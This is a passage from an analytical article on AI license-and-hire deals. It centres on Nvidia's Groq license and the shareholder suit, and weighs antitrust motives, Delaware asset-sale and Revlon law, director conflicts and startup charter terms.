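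The people left out of these deals may feel cheated, and some of them can sue. Buyers have mostly avoided the lawsuits and the resentment so far. Serebrin and Rubin sued Groq's directors, not Nvidia, and the resentment at Windsurf was directed largely at the founders who had left. But if directors begin to fear lawsuits, they may demand a higher price or a larger payment for ordinary shareholders before agreeing to a deal.

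### Is avoiding antitrust review the only motive?

Broughman and colleagues argue that the buyers' decisive motive was to get around antitrust law, rather than to save time or money. Older acqui-hires, they write, usually involved startups that had failed to raise more money. Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Scale were each worth at least $1 billion on paper and were not about to close. Deals of that size could easily bear the cost of a formal acquisition.

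In a New York Times report cited by Haekens, people involved in the deals said they wanted to get ahead in AI while avoiding regulatory scrutiny. The Times also reported that Meta and Scale executives chose their deal's structure because they worried about attracting regulators' attention. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, says that even buying a startup with a complementary product can lead to a long review or a rejection.

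The shift from acquisitions to license-and-hire deals also fits the argument that antitrust enforcement influences how companies structure deals. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind outright in 2014 for more than $500 million. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Impact of Antitrust Enforcement on Startup Exits*, which summarizes the research behind *No Exit*, US enforcers challenged three startup acquisitions in the eight years from 2012 to 2019 and 14 in the four years from 2020 to 2023.

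Wright disputes that story, saying that the agencies had been examining startup acquisitions for decades and that the Biden administration's record was not meaningfully different from earlier ones. The count of 14 doesn't settle this, because it includes 2020, when Donald Trump was still president and before Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, the enforcers usually credited with the crackdown, took office. Companies also kept making these deals in 2025, after both had left. That could mean enforcement was never the main reason, or that buyers expected the new officials to be just as strict with large technology companies.

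Wright's main point is that skipping the notification does not prevent a review. The agencies can investigate an unreported deal and sue after it closes. The FTC opened an investigation of Microsoft and Inflection and questioned Amazon about Adept, and the Justice Department has examined Nvidia's agreement with Groq, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*.

Wright thinks the structure also makes the buyer certain of closing and forces the agencies to challenge a finished deal. Before a merger closes, the government can win by showing that it is likely to harm competition, but Wright says judges tend to look for evidence of actual harm afterwards. He thinks most buyers would have chosen the same structure even if it had not saved them a filing.

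That last claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. The certainty of closing comes largely from having no waiting period, which is also why the agencies face a finished deal. If Nvidia had needed to notify the government and wait, it would have lost much of both advantages. Wright argues persuasively that these companies have not escaped antitrust law, but the advantages he describes still come from avoiding the usual procedure.

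*No Exit* also has a gap. It assumes a billion-dollar deal can absorb the expense of a formal acquisition, but a delay of six months or a year may hurt an AI company more than the legal fees. A buyer confident of winning approval might still prefer not to wait. Some of the startups also weren't thriving. Adept's founders were reportedly tired of raising money, and its investors seem to have made no profit, so that deal looks more like a rescue than the Groq deal does.

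The choice of a non-exclusive license is stronger evidence than the timing that buyers wanted to avoid antitrust reporting. A buyer that spends billions on technology would normally want to keep it from competitors. But US antitrust officials treat an exclusive patent license, unlike a non-exclusive one, as an acquisition that may need to be reported. A wish to avoid reporting would explain why one buyer after another accepted the weaker right. It would not fully explain the deals, because they also spared buyers unwanted staff, debts and customers, which would have been a benefit under any antitrust regime.

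### Why Nvidia is buying Hugging Face outright

Nine months after the Groq deal, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion in an ordinary acquisition, which Huang announced on September 3 in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) ranks it as Nvidia's second-largest deal, after Groq.

Nvidia wanted Groq's chip design and the engineers who could improve it, and it could get both without buying the company. Hugging Face's value, by contrast, lies mostly in its more than 18 million users. A license to its software would not give Nvidia those users or control of the platform, which holds over 3 million models.

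Hugging Face also does not make chips, whereas Groq competed with Nvidia. Antitrust agencies are usually most suspicious when a dominant company buys a rival, so Nvidia had more reason to fear a review of the Groq deal. The contrast is therefore consistent with both sides of the argument about motives. Nvidia is willing to go through merger review when it needs the whole company, but it may have been less willing when the company was a competitor.

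Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face shows the delay and antitrust scrutiny a buyer can face in an ordinary acquisition. Nvidia expects to close in the first half of 2027, between four and ten months after the announcement. In late October, Reuters reported that the Justice Department had asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI (*US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, carried by NDTV). Huang has promised that Hugging Face will stay open and that its users will not need Nvidia's hardware.

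While Nvidia's Hugging Face deal was pending, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 amid concerns about national security, and the board reinstated him on November 23, according to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the plan was still in place after the changes. The deal still needed regulators' approval as of December 4, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

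Shareholders also get a larger share of the money in the Hugging Face deal. They will receive about $11.9 billion, or about 92 cents of every dollar Nvidia spends, and up to $1 billion is for keeping employees. In the Groq deal, 85 cents of each dollar went to the company, which would have left about 67 cents for shareholders if Groq paid the full federal tax on its fee. Groq's shareholders kept the remaining business for a while, which narrows the difference somewhat.

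Nvidia also agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive license from Poolside, an AI coding startup, according to *Jensen Huang’s Resignation Raises Questions Over Nvidia’s Open AI Strategy* (Jolyen, 2026). That would be a license-and-hire deal only if Nvidia also hired Poolside's staff.

### The effect on startup jobs and funding

Startups often pay lower salaries than large companies and make up the difference with shares or options. Employees accept this because a successful sale or stock-market listing normally pays everyone who owns vested stock. Fridman argues that license-and-hire deals break this bargain, because the founders and a chosen group get good jobs and large payments while those left behind may hold worthless equity. One venture capitalist quoted by Fridman said that employees now have to work out whether they would be among those protected.

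This could affect recruiting. Suppose an engineer thinks a startup has a 20% chance of a successful sale, which would make the engineer's options worth $1 million. On average, the options are worth $200,000. If half of those sales became license-and-hire deals in which half the staff got nothing, the average would drop to $150,000. The startup would have to offer a higher salary or more options to attract the same person.

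Investors face a similar problem. They often back a startup because they believe in its founders, and Haekens warns that they may become more reluctant to invest if those founders can leave for a large company at any time. Investors' returns have varied widely. Accel, an early investor in Scale, expected to receive $2.5 billion after Meta's investment, while Adept's backers apparently got back only what they had put in.

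Defenders argue that these deals reward scarce skills and return money to investors, who can put it into new startups. Merger review can delay that money for a year or block the sale. Wright warns that treating the deals as disguised purchases of competitors could make it more expensive for startups to reach an exit, when investors and employees turn their shares into cash. The engineers who move may also do better than they would in an acquisition, because being able to refuse the job offer gives them more bargaining power than they would have if their employer were sold.

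That reply applies best to the people who leave. It does not help remaining employees whose options have become worthless, but whether that happens depends on the terms of each deal. Character.AI gave cash and equity to the staff who stayed, and Axios reported that Groq would pay its remaining employees for their vested shares. Windsurf's remaining staff depended on another buyer appearing. To protect themselves, employees could ask for contracts that treat a large license combined with mass hiring as a sale of the company, although a new recruit at a popular startup may have little leverage.

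Nobody has yet shown that the deals are making startups harder to staff or fund. Fridman and Haekens rely mainly on fears voiced by investors and commentators. *The new “exit,” how policy choices led us here*, from the startup advocacy group Engine, raises some of the same concerns about capital and talent but describes record investment in AI. With so much money going into AI, a moderate loss of confidence among employees or investors would be hard to detect.

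## Whether the deal was a sale that needed a shareholder vote

The plaintiffs claim that Groq sold substantially all of its assets without the shareholder vote that Delaware law requires. They have good evidence that Groq gave up most of what made it valuable. It is harder to show that the deal was a sale, because Groq still owns the technology it licensed to Nvidia, and the engineers Nvidia hired were not Groq's property to sell.

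### What Section 271 requires

Section 271 of Delaware's General Corporation Law allows a corporation to "sell, lease or exchange all or substantially all of its property and assets" on whatever terms its board thinks best, but only "when and as authorized" by holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock. The company must call a meeting with at least 20 days' notice and tell shareholders what they will vote on. Because the majority is of all outstanding voting stock, not voting has the same effect as voting no. Property of wholly owned subsidiaries counts as the corporation's own.

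At common law, the directors of a healthy company generally needed every shareholder's consent to sell the whole business. Delaware's legislature passed the first version of Section 271 in 1917. According to a 2020 Delaware court opinion, it did so to make clear that directors could sell everything if their shareholders approved. The defendants can cite that history to argue that lawmakers meant to make large sales easier and that a court shouldn't extend the statute to new kinds of deals. The plaintiffs can answer that the statute gave directors that power only on the condition that shareholders approve.

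At a startup, the shareholder vote can be a formality. Delaware lets shareholders approve a sale by written consent instead of at a meeting, unless the company's charter forbids it, so a few large holders may be enough. Startup shareholders also usually sign a voting agreement, which in some cases commits them in advance to voting a certain way on a sale of the company, as the law firm Gunderson Dettmer (2026) explains. If Groq's founder and main investors together held a majority, they could probably have approved the deal on December 24 without asking Serebrin and Rubin.

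That makes it harder for the plaintiffs to show that the missing vote changed the outcome. It also leaves unclear why Groq's board skipped such an easy step. The board may have believed that the law didn't require a vote. A vote would also have been awkward, since Groq would have been asking shareholders to approve a sale of its business while telling the public that it had licensed some technology and remained independent.

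### Whether a non-exclusive license can be a sale

The license Groq announced was non-exclusive, so in theory Groq could have licensed the same chip designs to another chipmaker the next day. Software companies grant non-exclusive licenses to their whole product thousands of times a year, and nobody thinks each one needs a shareholder vote.

The plaintiffs can point out that Section 271 also covers leases, so a transaction can need a vote even though the company still owns its property. But a tenant normally has exclusive use of a building until the lease ends. An exclusive license is much like a lease because it also shuts the owner out, while a non-exclusive license lets the owner keep using the licensed property.

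The Delaware Supreme Court addressed a related question in a case about Stream TV Networks, a developer of 3D screens that had agreed to transfer its assets to a new company controlled by its lenders. Stream's charter required a vote of one class of stock on any "sale, lease or other disposition" of substantially all its "assets or intellectual property" (Supreme Court of Delaware, 2022). The charter also required that vote for exclusive licenses covering substantially all of the intellectual property, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Glean Tech Fund II LP v. McIntosh* (2025), a later case about the storage company Clutter.

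The Supreme Court held that the charter required a vote. It called the wording of Section 271 "materially different" and did not decide whether the transfer was also a "sale, lease or exchange" under the statute. Groq's directors can still use the difference in wording to argue that Section 271 doesn't cover licenses, since it doesn't mention them. Lawyers who want shareholders to vote on licenses can write that into a charter, and even Stream's lawyers included only exclusive licenses.

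The plaintiffs' best answer probably depends on the terms of the license. The National Law Review summary of the complaint calls it "nominally nonexclusive", but Nvidia and Groq have described it only in general terms. If the agreement restricted Groq's use of its own designs, for instance by barring it from licensing them to Nvidia's main competitors, a judge could treat the license as exclusive based on the contract alone. Otherwise, the plaintiffs would have to argue that Groq's right to use its technology was worthless because the people who understood it had left.

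### Whether engineers are corporate assets

A company can't sell its employees. Open Casebook's *Mergers & Acquisitions* gives the example of an outdoor gear store. Someone who buys the store's land, building and inventory doesn't yet have a working business, because a buyer can't purchase relationships with staff and suppliers the same way. Groq's engineers were free to turn Nvidia down or to leave for another company at any time.

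But Groq owned some rights that made it harder for a competitor to hire the whole team. It owned its trade secrets and probably the inventions its engineers had made at work, and it could have sued an employer that used either without permission. The plaintiffs allege that Groq gave Nvidia a release to recruit its staff, and giving up a legal right for money is at least similar to a sale.

But the right may not have been worth much. If Nvidia paid the same proportion for the release as Microsoft paid for Inflection's promise not to sue over hiring, the release would account for about $800 million of Groq's $17 billion, far less than substantially all of the company.

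The plaintiffs can also point to the word "goodwill". Section 271 expressly includes goodwill among a corporation's assets, and Nvidia recorded most of the license fee as goodwill. If the word means the same thing in the statute as in accounting, the plaintiffs could say that Nvidia's own accounts show it buying a type of property the statute names.

The legal and accounting meanings of goodwill don't quite match. In older business law, goodwill mostly means a company's reputation and the likelihood that its customers will return, and Nvidia bought no customer contracts. Accountants include the workforce in goodwill because they don't treat it as a separate asset. So the goodwill entry partly reflects the view that Groq's engineers are not a separate asset, even though it seems to turn them into property.

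The departures may help the plaintiffs more as evidence of what Groq had left. A chip design needs people who can fix its faults, adapt it to new factories and write the software that runs on it. If nearly all of those people went to Nvidia under a plan that Groq's board approved, Groq's right to keep using the design was worth far less on December 25 than it had been two days earlier. A judge could consider that loss of value without treating the engineers as assets that Groq sold.

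### How much is "substantially all"

The statute does not define "substantially all". According to a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022), judges ask whether the assets were "quantitatively vital" to the corporation's operation, and whether the sale was out of the ordinary and substantially affected the corporation's "existence and purpose". The wording comes from *Gimbel v. Signal*, one of three Chancery cases that lawyers usually compare.

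| Case | What the company sold | Share of the company | Did shareholders have to vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gimbel v. Signal* (1974) | Signal's oil and gas business | 26% of assets, 41% of net worth and about 15% of revenue and earnings | No |
| *Katz v. Bregman* (1981) | Plant Industries' Canadian steel-drum business | 51% of assets, 45% of revenue and 52% of pre-tax operating income | Yes |
| *Hollinger v. Hollinger International* (2004) | The Telegraph newspaper group in Britain | About 57% of asset value and 49% of revenue | No |

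*Katz* and *Hollinger* are hard to reconcile on the numbers alone, because the judge in *Katz* required a vote on the smaller sale. The cases differ mainly in what each company had left. Plant Industries was giving up its most dependable source of profit and planned to move from steel drums to plastic ones. Hollinger International still owned the Chicago Sun-Times and other newspapers, which made money and could carry on without the Telegraph. The judge in *Hollinger*, Leo Strine, wrote that "substantially all" means "essentially everything". Most lawyers now treat this stricter reading as a better guide than the one in *Katz*.

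A rough calculation puts Groq well above all three. Nvidia paid $17 billion for the license, and in August 2026 investors valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion:

$17 billion ÷ ($17 billion + $3.5 billion) = 83%

This figure has several faults, and they don't all favor the same side. Without the $1 billion that investors added after the deal, the remaining business was worth about $2.5 billion, which raises the share to 87%. The valuation also dates from eight months after the deal, but a judge would want to know what Groq had in December 2025. Finally, the valuation measures Groq's equity, which is net of debt, while the $17 billion is a price for particular assets. If the remaining company owed $1 billion, its assets were worth $1 billion more than the calculation assumes.

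The bigger problem is that the 83% figure depends on assuming that Groq lost everything Nvidia gained. Nvidia may have paid far more than the technology was worth to Groq, because it could sell the chips to its own huge customer base or wanted to remove a competitor. Groq also kept the right to use what it licensed. An inventor who licenses a patent to one manufacturer for $10 million, and can still license it to others, hasn't given up $10 million of the patent's value.

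Comparing Groq before and after the deal avoids some of this. Investors valued the company at $6.9 billion in September 2025. If what remained was worth $2.5 billion, apart from the license money, Groq gave up about $4.4 billion, or 64% of its earlier value. This is approximate, because both valuations come from venture fundraising and the $2.5 billion reflects events in 2026. Still, 64% is a larger share than in *Katz* or *Hollinger*, though it is not "essentially everything".

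Revenue is evidence against treating the deal as a sale of substantially all of Groq's assets. In all three cases the judges considered how much of the company's sales would go to the buyer. Nvidia took no customer contracts or existing products from Groq, so by that measure Groq sold almost nothing. The plaintiffs would say, correctly, that sales are a poor measure of a young chip company, since investors had been paying for what the engineers would build next. A judge might still hesitate to find such a sale when every customer Groq had on December 23 was still its customer a week later.

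Signal started as an oil company in 1922, but the judge in *Gimbel* did not require a shareholder vote when it sold its oil business, because by then it had become a conglomerate that also made trucks and aircraft parts. So the plaintiffs can't win just by showing that Ross founded Groq to design chips. They need to show how little the remaining company could do on its own. The board's failure to find a buyer for that company supports their case, but the $1 billion the company raised within eight months of the deal does not.

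Each side has trouble keeping its arguments consistent. To defeat the Section 271 claim, the defendants would like to show that Groq kept a substantial business, but they also have to defend the low value that Groq allegedly put on that business when it bought out its smaller shareholders. If the business was worth almost nothing, Nvidia had taken nearly all of the company. The plaintiffs say the remaining company has little meaningful chip business, but they also say that Groq cheated them out of a valuable stake in it.

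The plaintiffs can argue the two points as alternatives. The remaining business may also have been worth much more in June, as a cloud company, than in December, as a chip company that had lost its designers. The defendants will find it harder to take different positions because Groq's board had to settle on a specific figure for the buyout.

### Form against substance

Even if the plaintiffs can show that Groq gave up almost everything, they still face Delaware's long-established doctrine of independent legal significance. Under this doctrine, courts generally let a company choose any lawful procedure for reaching a result, even when another procedure would have given shareholders more protection.

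The leading case began when Arco Electronics agreed to transfer all its assets to Loral Electronics in exchange for Loral shares. Arco would then dissolve and distribute those shares to its own shareholders, who would own part of the combined company, as they would after a merger. Martin Hariton, an Arco shareholder, argued that the deal was in substance a merger. That would have entitled him to an appraisal, in which a court sets a fair cash price for an objecting shareholder's shares. Delaware grants appraisal in many mergers but normally not in asset sales.

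In *Hariton v. Arco Electronics, Inc.* (1963), Chief Justice Southerland of Delaware rejected the argument that a court should treat an asset sale as a merger because of its effects. Delaware had one statute for mergers and another for asset sales, and Arco could use either. Pennsylvania's highest court had accepted that argument five years earlier in *Farris v. Glen Alden*, which recognized such a deal as a "de facto merger".

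Groq's directors can base a simple defense on *Hariton*. If the board followed the rules for licensing technology and releasing employees, a court shouldn't apply the rules for a different transaction just because the result looks similar. This approach also makes the law predictable. Both parties to an important technology license need to know when they sign whether shareholders have to approve it.

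The plaintiffs can reply that Arco's shareholders did vote. The court in *Hariton* was choosing between two procedures for transferring a whole business, and both required shareholder approval. Hariton wanted a right beyond that vote. The plaintiffs say Groq's shareholders got neither procedure. Because the plaintiffs claim that the deal fits the words of Section 271 itself, a court can decide that claim by ordinary statutory interpretation, without calling the deal a merger.

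The plaintiffs have some support for treating the license and the hiring as one transaction. Delaware courts sometimes combine the parts of a plan if they depended on each other or were meant from the start to produce a single result. In 2011 the Delaware Supreme Court considered whether Liberty Media had broken a promise to bondholders not to part with substantially all its assets by disposing of several businesses over about seven years. Applying New York law to the bonds, the court refused to count the disposals together because each was a separate decision made for its own reasons. The plaintiffs here have a much better argument for combining the steps because Groq licensed its technology and released its staff as part of the same deal.

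But combining the license and the hiring helps the plaintiffs only on the question of quantity. They would still have to show that the two together were a sale even though neither was one on its own, and they concede that no Delaware court has held that such a combination is a sale.

### What the Clutter ruling adds

In September 2025, three months before the Groq deal, Vice Chancellor Fioravanti decided a case in which a lender had sold all of a company's assets without a shareholder vote. The company, Clutter, had defaulted on a $20 million loan secured by those assets. The lender foreclosed, advertised an auction in two newspapers and sold the business less than two weeks after declaring the default. The only bidder was Iron Mountain, a records-storage company that already owned about 27% of Clutter. It paid $15 million and took on $15 million of debt. Clutter's shareholders got nothing.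 The investors who sued said the company had been worth $1.2 billion a year earlier.

Those investors argued that the foreclosure was void because Section 271 required a shareholder vote. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, explaining that Delaware law treats loans secured by a company's property differently from sales. Section 272 lets a board pledge the company's assets without a shareholder vote, so the lender must be able to collect without one too. Otherwise, lenders would charge startups more or refuse to lend.

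Groq's directors can cite the ruling because the judge considered the type of transaction as well as its effect. Clutter's shareholders had no right to vote even though they lost the entire business, which is clearly "substantially all" of it. But the reasoning depends heavily on Section 272, and no similar provision allows a board to license away a company's technology. Fioravanti also noted that the investors had not alleged that Clutter did anything to help bring about the foreclosure. Groq was not under pressure from a lender, and its board approved the deal.

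The legislature's response to the Stream TV case may help the defendants more. A year after the Supreme Court's decision, lawmakers amended Section 272 to specify when a company can give up pledged assets without a vote. They also protected a buyer who pays value in good faith if the parties get one of the conditions wrong. This shows that lawmakers can change these rules quickly when they want to. A judge could reasonably leave it to them to decide whether shareholders should vote on large licenses, especially since license-and-hire deals had been in the news for well over a year by late 2025.

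Based on public information, the Section 271 claim will probably fail unless the license restricted Groq more than its name suggests. Even if that claim fails, the plaintiffs could continue with their others, because directors owe fiduciary duties when they license technology as well as when they sell it.

### What a startup's charter can require

Besides Section 271, investors can look to the startup's charter, the founding document that it files with the state, which usually lists "deemed liquidation events". When one of these happens, the company has to pay its preferred shareholders as if it were closing down, even if it carries on. Most startups begin with forms published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade group, and investors usually prefer them, Gunderson Dettmer says.

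The standard NVCA definition has long covered mergers and the "sale, lease, transfer, exclusive license or other disposition" of substantially all of a company's assets. It is broader than Section 271 because it includes exclusive licenses and covers a series of related transactions, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a sale into stages. But a non-exclusive license seems to fall outside it, unless a court read "other disposition" broadly enough to include one. A judge might be reluctant to do that, because the word "exclusive" would then have no purpose.

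The effect can be large when a deal brings in a modest sum. Suppose investors paid $60 million for a startup's preferred stock, which they can convert into 40% of its shares, and founders and employees own the other 60% as common stock. The preferred stock entitles investors to the larger of $60 million or 40% of the proceeds. The startup then licenses its technology for $100 million, and most of its engineers leave. In this simplified example, it pays no tax and distributes all the money.

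If the license is a deemed liquidation event, the investors take their $60 million rather than 40% of the money, which would be only $40 million. The founders and employees share the other $40 million. If one word in the charter keeps the license from counting, and the company pays an ordinary dividend on every share, the investors get $40 million, which is $20 million less, and everyone else gets $60 million. The investors still have the right to be paid first if the company is sold, but with the engineers gone there may be little left to sell.

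If a company has several rounds of preferred stock, by default they share the preferred payments in proportion to what each is owed, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's discussion of the NVCA forms. Companies can instead agree to pay the newest investors first. The preferred shareholders can usually also vote not to treat a deal as a liquidation.

At Groq, the license fee far exceeded what investors had put in, so the definition of a deemed liquidation event would have mattered more for control, because preferred shareholders can often veto such an event. The published summaries of the complaint don't mention a claim based on Groq's charter. The absence of one would make sense if the charter used the standard wording, or if it gave the extra vote only to preferred shareholders.

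Some investors are now trying to close the gap with new charter terms. EquityZen, a marketplace for shares in private companies, describes terms that treat a "Material IP License or Personnel Transfer" as a liquidation event. If a company with such a clause licensed its core technology to a large buyer and its chief executive and main engineers moved there, the company would have to distribute the money as if it had been sold. EquityZen writes that these terms are becoming more common but gives no count.

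Investor protections covering license-and-hire deals don't appear to have reached the industry's standard forms. NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* describes its latest revision as covering new rules on foreign investment and bulk data, along with investments paid in stages, but doesn't mention license-and-hire deals. Investors who want that protection will probably have to negotiate it themselves.

A broader definition mainly protects preferred shareholders. In the example above, it would have cost the founders and employees $20 million. Employees who want protection would need a different clause, such as one that gives common shareholders a separate vote on a large license or one that makes employees' options vest when the license deal closes.

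### The reported late vote

Assaf Gilad of the Israeli newspaper Globes wrote on October 6 that, according to the plaintiffs, Groq's shareholders voted on the deal months after the companies had signed it. No other published account confirms this, and Groq has not said publicly whether a vote took place.

Other reports of the complaint differ on the shareholder vote. Rutz writes that the deal went ahead "without a stockholder vote". Tom's Hardware reports that the board is accused of denying only "some" shareholders a vote, as does Boursorama's *L'accord de 20 milliards de dollars entre Nvidia et Groq contesté*, which follows the Financial Times. The National Law Review summary stresses the lack of *advance* approval.

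All of these could be true. Groq's large investors may have consented in December while ordinary shareholders had no say, and a wider vote may have followed in 2026. Gilad may also have been referring to a later vote on Groq's conversion into an LLC rather than on the license. Delaware requires shareholders to approve a corporation's conversion into an LLC, and Groq's came months after the license.

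A vote taken months later would not have met the terms of Section 271. A corporation may sell its assets "when and as authorized", so approval has to come before the sale takes effect. The section also lets the board abandon a sale after shareholders approve it, which fits that reading because a board can't abandon a sale that has already closed.

Section 204 of Delaware's corporation law lets a board and its shareholders ratify an act that was within the company's power but lacked proper approval. The ratification takes effect from the date of the original act, and shareholders normally have 120 days to challenge it in the Court of Chancery. This could matter a great deal if the plaintiffs won on Section 271, because a sale that lacked the required vote might be void. The good-faith protection that lawmakers gave buyers of pledged assets in 2023 does not extend to ordinary sales.

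To use that procedure, however, Groq's board would have had to identify the missing approval and so admit that the deal needed a vote, which its directors presumably now deny. An ordinary shareholder resolution approving the license would avoid that admission, but it would be much weaker evidence that Groq had complied with the statute.

A late vote, whatever its legal effect, would have given shareholders little choice. A no vote in the spring of 2026 could not have brought the engineers back. Nvidia already had the technology, and Groq would have paid out most of the money by then under the plan Axios reported. Before the signing, shareholders could at least have asked for a higher price.

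## Whether the board had to seek the best price

The plaintiffs say Groq's directors should have tried to get the best price reasonably available, even if the deal needed no vote. They also say that several people who negotiated or approved the deal had personal reasons to accept less. How hard the deal will be to defend depends largely on which of three standards Vice Chancellor Will uses to judge the board.

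### How judges review a board's decision

The business judgment rule applies unless the plaintiffs show a reason for a stricter standard. Directors win under this rule if they were independent, informed themselves and had some rational purpose, even if the decision turned out badly.

A 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon established a stricter test, called enhanced scrutiny, for the sale of a company. Revlon's directors were resisting a takeover bid by the financier Ronald Perelman. They agreed to sell to the buyout firm Forstmann Little instead, and gave it an option to buy two divisions cheaply, which would have ended the bidding. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that once a break-up of Revlon was inevitable, the directors' job changed from preserving the company to getting shareholders the best price.

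Entire fairness is the strictest standard. It usually applies when most of the directors who approved a deal had a conflict of interest, or when a controlling shareholder was on both sides of it.

| Standard | When it applies | What the judge asks |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment | By default | Did independent, informed directors have a rational reason for the decision? |
| Revlon's enhanced scrutiny | The board sells control or breaks up the company | Did the directors act reasonably to get the best price available? |
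| Entire fairness | Most directors had a conflict, or a controlling shareholder was on both sides | Were the process and the price both fair? |

Suppose a board sells a company for $100 million without calling a competitor that might have paid $110 million. Under the business judgment rule, the directors can say they preferred a certain sale, and the case probably ends there. Under Revlon, they have to show that not calling was reasonable. If most of them had accepted jobs with the buyer, they would have to prove that they dealt fairly with shareholders and that $100 million was a fair price. A judge can seldom decide fairness without evidence, so these cases often survive a motion to dismiss, which gives defendants a strong reason to settle.

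Vice Chancellor Fioravanti's November 2025 ruling on the sale of the drug company Paratek shows how much the choice of review standard matters. According to EIN Presswire's *Delaware Court Applies Corwin to Dismiss Fiduciary Duty Claims*, he would normally have applied Revlon because investors had bought all of Paratek for cash. But he dismissed the case because shareholders had approved the sale after receiving the important facts. Under *Corwin*, a 2015 Delaware Supreme Court decision, such a vote restores the business judgment rule, provided that nobody coerced the shareholders and the deal did not already call for entire fairness review.

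Groq's directors can't use that defense for the license if, as the plaintiffs allege, shareholders did not vote before it closed. A vote would have delayed the deal and required the board to disclose its terms, including what Ross and Madra would receive. It could also have ended most of this lawsuit early.

### Whether the license triggered Revlon

In a 1990 opinion on Time's purchase of Warner, the Delaware Supreme Court described two situations in which Revlon duties apply. The first is when a company starts an active search for a buyer or reorganizes in a way that clearly breaks it up. The second is when a company responds to a bidder by abandoning its long-term strategy and seeking another deal that breaks it up. Four years later, the court made clear that a sale of control is enough on its own, in a case where Paramount's directors had agreed to a merger that would have put Sumner Redstone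 in control of the combined company. Shareholders can collect a premium for control only once, so their directors have to bargain for it.

The plaintiffs argue that the Nvidia deal broke up Groq. Nvidia got the chip technology and the team, and the board then looked for a buyer for the rest before cashing out the smaller shareholders. By the summer of 2026, outside shareholders who hadn't reinvested had only cash, just as they would after an ordinary sale.

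The plaintiffs could lose the claim about the missing vote and still win on Revlon, because the Revlon claim does not depend on whether a non-exclusive license counts as a "sale" under Section 271. Judges created the Revlon duty, so they can look at what happened to the company without fitting the deal into the words of a statute.

The defendants can reply that Groq was never sold. Nvidia acquired no votes, and the same people owned Groq on December 25 as on December 23. The company still had its patents, its customers and billions of dollars in cash. The Delaware Code puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, and directors regularly license technology or sell whole divisions without taking on Revlon duties. In a 2009 case about the chemical company Lyondell, the Delaware Supreme Court said these duties arise when a company begins a transaction that will result in a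 change of control. The license by itself didn't change who controlled Groq.

The strongest evidence for either side would be evidence of what the directors were planning in December. If board papers show that they had already decided to pay out the money and end the outside shareholders' ownership, the license looks like the main step in winding up those shareholders' investment. Axios's report of a payout schedule within days of the deal supports this. But Axios also reported that employees who stayed would get a stake in the continuing business, which suggests the board expected it to have a future. If the directors first considered a buyout in the spring, after failing to find a buyer, the December license would be harder to treat as part of a break-up.

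The plaintiffs have a better argument here than under Section 271, because the judge could find that the deal broke up Groq even though the company kept legal title to its designs. They are still asking the court to extend the law, and even a win on this point would not make every director liable.

### What Ross and Madra stood to gain

The plaintiffs object to the talks Ross and Madra allegedly had about their own jobs at Nvidia. They argue that an executive who hopes to work for a buyer may bargain less hard, or ignore buyers who would not offer a job.

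The plaintiffs can probably show that the jobs created a conflict. In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, Will (2026) allowed a claim to proceed against a director of Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener maker, who had secretly negotiated a $1.4 million consulting agreement connected with the company's sale. The opinion also cites an earlier ruling that presumed, at this stage of a case, that a payment of more than half a million dollars was important enough to affect a director's judgment, according to the text in LAW.co's *Seetal Dodiya v. Michael E. Franklin* (2026). Ross's award from Nvidia is not public, but if Nvidia had divided its $3 billion of stock equally among 400 employees, each would have received $7.5 million.

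A conflict of interest alone doesn't make an executive liable. Paratek's shareholders alleged that its executives had steered the company toward buyers who would keep employing them. Fioravanti assumed that the executives had a conflict but dismissed the claims because the shareholders had not alleged facts showing that the executives hid important information from the board. An executive who hides such information or otherwise misleads the board may commit what Delaware lawyers call "fraud on the board". A court can then apply entire fairness even if most directors were independent.

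The chief executive of Mindbody, which made software for fitness studios, lost such a case. The executive had favored the private equity firm Vista, partly for the job and wealth a sale would bring, and gave it an advantage over other bidders. After a trial, the Court of Chancery awarded shareholders another $1 a share, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the executive's liability in 2024.

Groq's directors must have known that Ross and Madra were leaving, because hiring them was part of the deal. The plaintiffs need to show more, for example that the board didn't know how much Ross and Madra would receive, or that the two discouraged interest from another buyer. The published accounts of the complaint don't mention a rival bidder.

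In an ordinary sale, a board can tell executives not to discuss jobs with the buyer until the two companies agree on a price. That is difficult in a license-and-hire deal because what the buyer will pay depends on which employees will join it. But Groq's board could have asked an independent director to negotiate the license fee while Ross and Madra discussed their jobs separately.

Ross also had a reason to want a high fee, because founders normally own many shares. The defendants will say this gave him the same interest as other shareholders, but that was true only for the money that went through Groq. The plaintiffs say Ross could accept less for his shares and make up the difference in Nvidia stock.

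### Directors who represent venture funds

Lawyers call a fund manager who sits on a startup's board a dual fiduciary, because the manager owes duties to both the startup's shareholders and the fund's investors. The two duties can conflict if the fund owns preferred stock and most employees own common stock.

The leading Delaware case is about Trados, a translation-software company that sold itself for $60 million in 2005. Its executives received $7.8 million under a bonus plan, preferred shareholders received the other $52.2 million, and common shareholders got nothing. The venture funds among the preferred shareholders had little reason to wait for a better offer, because they would collect most of the first $57.9 million left after the bonuses. Common shareholders would have benefited from waiting if Trados had a real chance of becoming much more valuable.

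In 2013 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster found that most of Trados's directors had conflicts and had made little effort to consider common shareholders. The directors still won, because he concluded that Trados had no realistic prospect of growing enough to give the common stock any value, so zero was a fair price for it.

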